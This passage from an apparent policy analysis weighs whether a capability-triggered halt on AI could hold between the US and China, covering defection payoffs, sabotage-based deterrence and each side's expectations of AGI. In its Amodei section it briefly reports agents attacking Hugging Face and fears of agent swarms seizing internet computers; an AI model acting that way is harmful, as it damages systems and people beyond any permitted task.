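In this example, c is again zero, which leaves out catastrophe, and g is still 20, while C is 4, D is 2 and F is 6. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 38 and the right side is 4.8, so restraint holds easily. If the chance is 50 per cent, the left side falls to 2 and the right side rises to 12, so restraint fails. The countries and the prize are the same in both cases, but in the second there are far fewer rounds left, on average, in which to punish a defector.

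This is close to the critics' objection to capability-triggered halts. If a trigger fires late, AGI may already be near, so p is low. Abraham and colleagues keep p constant, though they acknowledge that the chance of AGI may rise as research accumulates. If both governments could see that chance rising, the agreement might weaken before the trigger fired, because each would expect the other to stop holding back.

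However, the model fits an agreement on pace better than a halt, because a country on the baseline path is still developing AGI and one of the two countries always gets it. While a successful halt lasted, neither country would receive A or B. Both would avoid the risks but also give up the benefits, so R could be lower than in the model and the temptation to defect correspondingly greater.

The size of the gain also depends on the assumptions that the two countries have identical payoffs and the same beliefs about risk and reward, and that each knows what the other stands to win. Abraham and colleagues recognise that a country might value first place more than its rival does, or might benefit from letting the rival go first. If the second country could copy AGI cheaply and B rose from 20 to 80, g would fall from 20 to 5, and a much smaller shared cost would remove the gain from cheating.

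*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but when the game is played once, both countries choose sabotage. Incentives to compete grow stronger when Root adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, and stronger still with repeated play and pre-emptive strikes. Repeated play can sustain restraint in the textbook game, but it makes the rivalry worse in Root's model.

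### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

If nobody can punish a state after it wins, its rivals have to act before it does. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence on this basis, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). States would threaten to disable any AI project that looked like a bid for dominance, and each would hold back from such a bid because it expected the others to carry out the threat.

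*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this kind of deterrence to American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme, because the attack comes before the rival has the weapon. Mutual assured destruction, which the name recalls, instead threatens a response to the weapon's use. The main red line is fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design the next generation. A state could begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, then strike data centres, and eventually threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with smaller attacks would give the rival a chance to back down.

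Hendrycks and Khoja think such threats are feasible because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to hide underground. Most laboratories are also poorly protected against foreign intelligence services, and the supply of the best chips is easy to interrupt.

Rivals can reduce the expected gain from defecting by lowering the chance of success or by making failure more costly. Let L be what the defector gets in each round after they stop it. It will comply if its chance of success is no higher than (R − L)/(W − L). Keep W at 50 and R at 3:

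- If L is 1, the defector complies only if it expects its rivals to stop it at least 96 per cent of the time.
- If L is −50, because they would also attack its economy or armed forces, a 47 per cent chance of being stopped is enough.
- If L is 3, a failed bid leaves it no worse off than compliance, so any chance of success is worth taking.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND believe that the last case is close to the truth. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, the RAND group argues that a state loses essentially as much by halting its own AI programme as by suffering a MAIM attack, since the programme is lost either way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would confirm its intentions to everyone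 else.

Delaney puts rough probabilities on the proposal, taking the United States as the leader and China as its challenger. He thinks it 70 per cent likely that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect that, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if it did so, 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down. The chance of the whole sequence happening is therefore about 25 per cent. This is not the chance of stopping a particular bid, but it gives little reason to think that a defector would expect to be stopped 96 times out of 100.

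### Objections about timing and escalation

The red line may come too late. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that waiting for systems able to automate AI research is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". A state might then gain a decisive advantage too quickly for rivals to detect and respond. A state could also approach the line in steps so small that none seemed to justify an attack. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, focuses on how poorly states can see a rival's progress, which means a sudden jump in capability might catch them unprepared.

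Even a quick attack might only slow the project down. If a training run is corrupted, the developer can go back to an earlier saved version. The MIRI essay estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, hit only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In two sets of war games about advanced AI, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept making progress. MIRI concedes that war games are weak evidence, but repeated delay is also plausible when both governments can rebuild what they lose.

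A delayed defector may still win in the end, so rivals would probably have to threaten targets beyond the AI project to outweigh the prize. MIRI describes this as a shift from deterrence by denial, which makes the bid likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which makes a state regret the bid even if it succeeds. In the formula, rivals would be reducing L because they could not reduce the chance of success enough. MIRI considers punishment more dangerous because it is more likely to lead to uncontrolled escalation.

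The state making the threat may be afraid to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war, and if American leaders expected this, the threat would not restrain them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), add that once projects were well protected against cyberattack and other sabotage, only a threat of missile strikes would remain, a situation they call dangerously unstable. They expect deterrence to slow AI development but not to halt it permanently.

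Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, long enough for rivals to intervene. If that time proved too short, states could use the inspections they had obtained under threat to support an earlier red line. They also argue that a race to superintelligence would create the danger of escalation with or without their proposal. States would already have reasons to strike early on poor intelligence, and clear warnings and graduated attacks would make a miscalculation less likely.

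Their answer on escalation is fair as a comparison with an unregulated race, but it is less reassuring to the parties to a halt, who need the threat to stop a defector and not just to make a crisis more orderly. Their answer on timing depends on inspections that governments have yet to accept. MIRI considers this circular, because states would need to detect a red line being crossed before they could make the threat that is supposed to secure the inspections.

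A treaty could break that circle by providing for inspections from the start. It could also define violations in advance, so that a saboteur would be enforcing an agreed rule rather than acting on its own reading of a rival's intentions. But if the halt began only when AI could automate its own research, the parties would still have little time to act. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power.

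Other researchers propose making a rival's lead less dangerous to the states behind it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring AI-fuelled conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance instead of threatening preventive war. A state that could withstand a rival's lead would have less to fear from complying while the rival cheated, and the rival would gain less by cheating. Neither effect would require attacking a data centre, but both depend on whether a lagging state could protect itself against a much more capable AI.

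## What American officials and strategists expect from being first

How tempted a government is to break a halt depends on what it expects to gain from being first, even if that expectation is wrong. Americans who talk about winning the AI race expect different gains. Some expect the first country to build AGI or superintelligence to gain lasting dominance over all others. Many more expect the leading country to become richer, better armed and more influential, as it might by leading in any important technology.

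The difference matters greatly to a would-be defector. With the payoffs used earlier, a victory worth 50 a round justified a gamble at any chance of success above 4 per cent, while a victory worth 5 would require a better than even chance.

### Official reports and plans

In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission came close to describing AGI as a decisive prize. Congress set up this bipartisan commission to advise it on the security side of economic relations with China. The commission chiefly recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted multi-year government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for AI in defence procurement.

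The recommendation does not specify what AGI would let the United States do to China, although the comparison with the bomb suggests a decisive weapon. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. He was claiming a first-mover advantage, which falls well short of domination. The Commission cannot commit Congress to anything, though Helberg has since joined the government as an under secretary of state.

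The Trump administration opened its July 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States was in a race for "global dominance in AI". On its own, the phrase resembles Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, but the plan's measures are mostly commercial, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The administration wanted to remove regulations, build data centres faster, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI for the government, especially for the Defense Department.

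The Plan is more precise about what the winner would gain, stating that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards and reap broad economic ..." (quoted in American Global Strategies, 2026). A country with the second-largest ecosystem would have less influence over standards and smaller benefits, but it would not be at the winner's mercy. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, also described victory in terms of market share, with the world running on American rather than Chinese technology.

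An official who measures victory by market share could accept part of a halt, because American companies could keep selling their existing models and chips abroad while frontier training stopped. But Chinese companies, which already give capable models away, could catch up to the permitted level, and American companies would then have to compete with them on price. In this official's view, the United States would lose its lead under a halt even if everybody complied.

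### Trump, Vance and the advisers of two administrations

In Dublin on 13 September 2026, President Trump played down the need to check AI development because he worried about ceding America's edge to China (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics, and said winning would help address the technology's risks.

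The next day, he wrote on his social media platform that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the full post, reproduced in TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*, he also alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centres that he said pleased only China.

Trump did not say what the winner would win, and his post does not mention AGI or a military breakthrough, though the slogan would fit a belief in a decisive advantage. Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power* reported a further comment in which he said that the United States was far ahead of every other country and warned, "Don't kill the Golden Goose." That sounds more like a wish to protect a source of wealth than an expectation of a weapon that would end all rivalry.

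His remark that winning would help with the risks may be a greater obstacle to a halt than the slogan. If a president believes the leading country is best placed to manage the danger, a test showing that AI has become dangerous gives him a reason to stay ahead. Vice President JD Vance was more open to regulation and said the administration wanted to be thoughtful about the risk. But he compared the companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse, and he too stressed keeping the advantage over China.

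Trump's advisers have disagreed about whether AGI is close. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". An official who believes this has no reason to expect a decisive advantage from being first anytime soon. He also has little reason to sign an agreement to halt AI development at a dangerous level of capability, since he doubts that level is near.

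The Biden administration apparently contained more believers. According to Transformer, key officials came to believe that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would seize lasting dominance. The wish to keep China from getting there first partly explains the export controls on advanced chips that the administration introduced in October 2022 and later tightened. This is a journalist's reconstruction of what officials thought, which is weaker evidence than a signed policy, although the export controls are consistent with it.

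They are also consistent with a more modest belief, since a government might deny chips to a military rival simply to stay stronger than it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of the controls, says that American officials feared China would use AGI to gain "unspecified advantages". It still presents belief in a decisive strategic advantage as widespread among policymakers and most think tanks. That may have been true of the people who designed the controls, but it does not fit Krishnan or Sacks.

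### Advice from consultancies and think tanks

American Global Strategies, a consultancy co-founded by Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien, argues strongly for leadership in AI but doesn't claim that being first would be decisive. In a May 2026 paper, the firm predicts that countries that fall behind will depend on foreign technology and be vulnerable to coercion, and suggests that AI could quickly eclipse nuclear weapons and electricity as a source of national power. But it calls the race "a marathon, not a sprint" and expects the outcome to depend on which country innovates and wins foreign customers fastest.

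The firm does use the word "decisive", but for a much smaller advantage. It argues that commanders who combine data from satellites and sensors faster than their opponents will have a decisive advantage on the battlefield. An army with that advantage could still face a rival with hypersonic missiles, cheap drones and a nuclear arsenal. Whether an American statement about a "decisive" advantage from AI supports the objection to halts therefore depends on which meaning the speaker had in mind.

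Some think-tank work, including the MAIM proposal for deterrence by sabotage, assumes a larger prize for being first. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote that proposal, had earlier chaired the National Security Commission on AI, an official body that in 2021 recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Other researchers advise working with China on the danger. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to draw up joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, and to prepare ways of verifying them.

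### Aschenbrenner's military case

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that being first would be decisive. He held no public office. Shortly after publishing the essays, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. He therefore profits if people believe his argument, though he may also have invested because he believes it.

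Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give its owner the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best humans and working day and night. If they worked on weapons, they might fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. He imagines the twentieth century at that speed, with armies going from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic aircraft and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that. Robots would also take over factory work, so the leader could build better drones and missile interceptors than its rivals, and far more of them.

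Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the American-led coalition in numbers and had had plenty of time to dig in. The coalition had better guided weapons, sensors, aircraft and tank sights, along with early stealth technology, which Aschenbrenner treats as a lead of 20 to 30 years. It won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

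Together, the two steps give the size of the lead that a state would need. If a century of progress takes ten years, each year brings ten years of progress at the ordinary pace, so a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. Aschenbrenner says that a lead of "a year or two or three" on superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's.

By the same arithmetic, a six-month lead is worth only about five years of ordinary progress, much less than the coalition had. Yet a defector from a halt could probably count on a lead of only months before its rivals noticed and resumed their own training. Aschenbrenner argues separately that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate AI of roughly human ability from AI far beyond it. The earliest superintelligences might then be enough by themselves for a decisive military advantage,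 if they could disable opposing forces by hacking, direct small swarms of drones against enemy leaders or help to develop biological weapons.

He considers it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive, but only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. The Gulf War is not evidence that so short a lead would be enough. His claim that arms control would fail because breakout would be too tempting therefore depends on the more speculative half of his military case.

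Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear power could threaten to destroy its attacker's cities even as its army collapsed. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let the leading country remove that threat by striking first. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. Millions of drones the size of mice could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived. He infers all of these capabilities from the expected speed of research, and nuclear strategists have challenged this inference in particular. He acknowledges that nobody knows the limits of science or how much frictions would slow progress.

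Even so, Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to slow down. He argues that a two-year lead would let it "cash in" part of that lead, for instance by delaying for six months during an intelligence explosion to make its systems safer. If the lead were only two months, he expects it would have no such margin and would almost certainly race. He believes the leader would gain a decisive advantage, but he still accepts restraint as long as the leader chooses it alone and stays ahead afterwards.

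### Amodei in 2024 and 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a similar position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. Its members would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. They would use the technology to gain military superiority and offer a share of its benefits to countries that cooperated. Their worst adversaries would become isolated and eventually be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world", a phrase that the Cairo Review essay quotes.

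This comes close to claiming a decisive advantage, because the strategy works only if the coalition's lead becomes so large that its opponents see no point in competing. Amodei didn't predict that the coalition would disarm them by force. Transformer notes that he credited the strategy to a draft from RAND.

Two years later, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI's growing ability to help build its successors had made it advance drastically faster since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

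Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators continuous access similar to that of their own staff, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He said that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress, so even the full plan is much weaker than a capability-triggered halt.

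His view of China changed less. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he still asked Washington to sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on the remote use of data centres abroad. Tarun Chhabra had made a similar case to the Senate on Anthropic's behalf, calling access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Chhabra had been a technology adviser in the Biden White House, and he testified that it had not acted decisively or quickly enough to extend the American lead.

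In 2024, Amodei wanted to use the lead mainly to pressure adversaries. In 2026, he also wanted it to give democracies time to work on safety. But he wrote that if they slowed by more than their lead over China, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes Chinese models as consistently months behind American ones on general tests. If the lead is that short, the democracies probably could not get that extra time without Chinese cooperation.

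Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, also asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody she spoke to had a clear answer, and she concluded from American policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". A government that doesn't know how large a lead is enough would never reach the point of accepting restraint, although its officials might sincerely say they favoured restraint once the country was far enough ahead.

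Amodei restated his position on 30 November 2026, in a second part to his essay. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wrote for the group that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. But if China seemed determined to race regardless, the group would consider losing bad enough to justify ending the pause, and would have the United States resume as slowly as it could "without losing to China".

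### Dissent over the race

Other critics question whether a lead in AI would bring the power that Amodei expects. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the leader would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in a frontier model would turn into military domination. Manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also decide wars. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant.

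Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, expressed a similar doubt by distinguishing between two races. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) described a familiar competition with China for economic and military supremacy, which he wanted the United States to dominate, and a race towards AGI or superintelligence, in which humanity competes against its own creations. He warned that confusing the two "invites catastrophe". He thought the AGI race with China could be survived but not won, and he called for a treaty with Beijing.

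In the same talk, Beall said that AGI could give a country a decisive and potentially permanent strategic advantage, and that states might be tempted to start a war to prevent a rival from getting it. But he objected that nobody yet knows how to build advanced systems that can be reliably steered, so the country that finished first might not be able to use that advantage. This combination of beliefs is unusual, and it matters to a drafter because it shows that an American strategist can expect a decisive advantage from being first and still want a treaty.

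Beall wants the armed forces to adopt AI much faster while states hold back from superintelligence. That distinction would be hard to write into an agreement, because a halt could not easily permit the next general-purpose model for military use and forbid it for research.

The physicist Max Tegmark rejected the democratic coalition's strategy more completely. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he called it fundamentally flawed and against American national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

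Transformer's article raises another problem: many of the people who described AI as a race with China stood to gain from doing so. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The following year, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

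Opponents of regulation came to use the argument regularly. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, described the incentive: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In 2024, opponents of a California bill on safety testing used a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to claim that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments to the government on the coming AI Action Plan, and invoked it in support of every proposal. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won large defence contracts, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement after Trump's inauguration in 2025 to tell the new president that America must win the "AI War".

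None of this proves that the companies were wrong, and Transformer says some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. Transformer is also connected to the dispute, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which the article names among the influences on Biden's policy. Still, the history is a reason to discount what executives say about China when they are asking for contracts or lighter rules. It also helps explain why American politicians so freely describe AI as a race without saying what winning would mean.

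### The beliefs of those who would decide

Few of the people who clearly expect a decisive advantage now hold power over American policy. Aschenbrenner is an investor, Beall has left the Pentagon, and the Biden officials whom Transformer described are out of office. Amodei runs a company the president has attacked by name. A halt would need the president's agreement and, if it took the form of a treaty, the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Trump and Vance have said American leadership is valuable and that they intend to keep it, but neither has publicly made Aschenbrenner's argument.

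Nearly all American officials and strategists hold the more modest belief that staying ahead in AI will bring wealth and influence, and this could be enough to prevent an agreement. It gives a president a reason not to sign even if he doesn't expect the leader to dominate the world. Once he had signed, however, he would have less to gain from secretly breaking the agreement than a president who did expect that.

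However, officials' beliefs will matter most when the halt falls due. Krishnan dismissed imminent AGI before the rapid progress that Amodei described in September 2026. If inspectors announced that a model could do the work of a leading AI research team, such scepticism would be hard to maintain, and officials who had thought of AI as a market to win might come to see it much as Aschenbrenner does. The strong belief is a minority view among American decision-makers today, but the event that triggers the halt could spread it quickly.

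## What Chinese leaders and strategists expect from advanced AI

Chinese leaders expect strategic advantage from AI. In public, they talk mostly about using it in factories, laboratories and government offices, with gains that build up over years. They rarely describe the advantage as depending on reaching AGI first. A government that expected gradual gains would have less to win by breaking a halt at a particular threshold than one that expected the first superintelligence to end all rivalry.

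The evidence comes from people with different authority and motives. Officials have to act on Party and state documents. Officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) argue about future wars in journals and newspapers, but their views may never become policy. Company heads have investors and customers to impress, and academics have to show that their research serves the government's goals.

### From the 2017 plan to the 15th Five-Year Plan

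In July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which, as Transformer notes, aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, a 2025 American analysis, traces the official pursuit of AGI to this plan because the plan's research topics include "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". But the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, which can be used for many tasks but may be much less capable than people. Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, considers "general-purpose AI" the safe reading for 2017.

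Xi Jinping told the Politburo in October 2018 that AI was a key lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2025, in the Jamestown Foundation's translation, he urged the same body to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". But nothing in the Chinese phrase, *zhanling xianji, yingde youshi*, means "decisive". *Xianji* is the opening that goes to whoever moves early, and elsewhere in the same article Jamestown translates the phrase as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". Xi was asking for a first-mover advantage, and in the quoted remarks he does not suggest that China could use it to dominate everyone else.

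In August 2025, the State Council issued its "AI+" guidelines for spreading AI through the economy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The Council expected AI to bring a "revolutionary leap in productive forces" and wanted more scientific models, more AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and companies built around AI from the start. The Jamestown Foundation sees the guidelines as a sign that AGI has become a national goal, although officials could achieve all of these aims with systems well short of AGI.

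The article's evidence from local government is mixed. It cites contests in Inner Mongolia and Anhui for applications of "general AI", but "general-purpose AI" seems the more natural translation. Its better example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city and two ministries backed from 2020 to build agents with core human cognitive abilities.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, was published in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that it mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan. In Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, the government promises to encourage work on agents and robots "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Qian points out that the plan deals separately with general-purpose models, so by "general AI" its drafters now probably mean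 AGI. However, the executive summary does not mention AGI, and an online post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, criticizes the plan for giving it less than half a sentence in 140 pages.

The drafters are more explicit about where they expect an advantage. They want China to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications", which include managing the power grid, breeding crops, helping rural doctors with diagnosis and putting robots into jobs that are dangerous or that employers cannot fill. They also promise feasibility studies for very large computing clusters, which could serve frontier training as well as everyday use.

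Chorzempa nonetheless finds the Chinese plan strikingly similar to the American AI Action Plan in treating AI as crucial to strategic competition. He quotes the Chinese plan on winning "the strategic initiative" and storming "heavily fortified positions". In *China's next five-year bet*, an article for the German institute MERICS, Arcesati writes that the Party leadership regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. Leaders could hold these views and still expect most of AI's benefits to come from adoption.

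Chinese interest in AGI has also fallen at times. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* quotes an account of the 2024 meeting of the national legislature, where most delegates saw AGI as a distant goal detached from China's economic reality. A year earlier, some had supported an AGI moonshot.

### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA expects AI to bring a kind of war it calls "intelligentized warfare". PLA theorists describe this as the last in a sequence of stages, following "informatized" warfare, in which networks let sensors, weapons and headquarters share information. In intelligentized warfare, AI would also interpret that information and help commanders act on it. China's 2019 defence white paper, as quoted in the Sun Journal, said intelligent warfare was "on the horizon".

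Chinese strategists expect AI to speed up command. A 2017 Strategy Bridge essay whose title begins *数字化* ("digitisation") explains that AI would help the PLA use information at machine speed. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* describes a proposed "battlefield perception system" that would turn targeting data into a choice of targets for commanders. Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University, quoted in The Washington Times (2019), expected the side with better algorithms to predict the course of a battle quickly and accurately, and thought this superiority would ultimately produce superiority in fighting.

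Chinese writers also expect unmanned systems to take the central role in combat while people withdraw from the front line, according to Iida (2022), a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. CSBA reports that Chinese theorists see the most scope for autonomy in the air.

Iida writes that commanders would share decisions with AI, each making up for the other's weaknesses. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, an American study published in 2021, found that most Chinese writers want people to remain in command, especially at the strategic level, with only limited human control over machines at lower levels. They see AI as a tool for generals and do not imagine a superintelligence that plans the war for them.

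Most of this describes a gradual contest. CSBA's theorists expect autonomous systems to replace front-line troops gradually. A RAND study describes Chinese military planning that looks beyond full modernisation in 2035 to a "world-class military" by 2050. According to the study, the results will depend largely on whether the PLA can use AI for military purposes and combine it with the joint operations it already plans. The PLA needs new data systems, weapons and training as well as better algorithms, and a single laboratory breakthrough is unlikely to provide them all.

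Iida also reports an argument that the change could be revolutionary, depending on how far AI develops, and Li treats better algorithms as a way to win wars. Both ideas allow for a large military advantage, but neither includes a point after which a rival could never recover. A Chinese officer, like Americans who talk of decisive advantage on the battlefield, might expect AI to decide a war but not to end the rivalry between the two countries.

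PLA writing needs careful reading, because some of it is closer to popular journalism than to doctrine. The American naval institute CMSI (2024) translated a PLA Navy newspaper article about a hand-sized attack robot called "Killer Bee", supposedly displayed at a United Nations weapons conference in November 2017. The description closely matches the fictional drone in *Slaughterbots*, a film that campaigners against autonomous weapons released that month and showed at the conference. The writer may have mistaken the fictional drone for a real weapon. Most of the more serious studies predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they are poor evidence of what the PLA now expects from frontier models.

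### Eddie Wu's roadmap to superintelligence

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has come closer to the American vision than Chinese officials have. On 24 September 2025, he told the company's annual conference in Hangzhou that AGI was a certainty and that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal. In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, the newsletter writer afraw (2025) called the speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence.

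TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) summarised Wu's roadmap as three phases, in which AI first acquires general intelligence, then acts autonomously, and finally improves itself. According to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), he expected AGI to free people from 80 per cent of routine work, and superintelligence to create "super scientists" and "super engineers".

In Qian's account of Wu's reasoning, AI can't keep improving itself on a fixed store of data, which contains only what people have already expressed, so it has to learn from the physical world. As it spread into more physical settings, it could build its own training infrastructure, choose better data and redesign its own models, until it surpassed what it had learned in training. This is a form of the self-improvement that Leopold Aschenbrenner expects to produce a decisive advantage, but Wu's version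 depends on wide deployment as well as on what happens inside one laboratory.

Wu also expected more than one winner. He thought five or six cloud platforms would dominate the world market, and he wanted Alibaba's to be one of them. Alibaba would keep its Qwen models open so that other companies could build on them, much as phone makers build on Android.

By November, Wu was telling a conference in Wuzhen that AGI already existed, according to *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025). His claim implies that reaching AGI does not settle the contest, because several companies are still competing. He might still think that superintelligence would settle it.

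Wu also had a commercial interest in promoting AI. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) to AI infrastructure over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year, and in the Hangzhou speech he promised to spend more. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. Alibaba's budget is large, but it does not suggest that the company expects whoever reaches superintelligence first to take everything.

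The Jamestown Foundation treats Wu's speech as a sign that the Party-state now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary, but a chief executive speaking at his own trade conference is weak evidence of the Party-state's views. Brookings regards Wu and Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, as exceptions among Chinese developers, most of whom compete on efficiency, adoption and links with physical products.

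### A slower road through robots

Wu and Liang are not alone, however. In January 2026, Tsinghua University and the developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, held AGI-Next, a summit for leading Chinese researchers, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Qian lists many scientists and founders who have named AGI as their goal, but finds that they often picture it differently from their American counterparts. Many expect AI to need a body. A robot would act in the world, use the results to improve its model, and act again. Each cycle would take much longer than it takes an AI system to rewrite its own code.

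Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, a pioneer of this approach in the 1980s, describes three stages: language models interact with people, then agents interact with virtual worlds, and finally robots interact with the physical world. Others would rather focus on applying AI. Gong Ke, who heads a state institute for AI strategy, thinks delivering AI to everyone matters more to China than pursuing AGI, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, takes a similar view.

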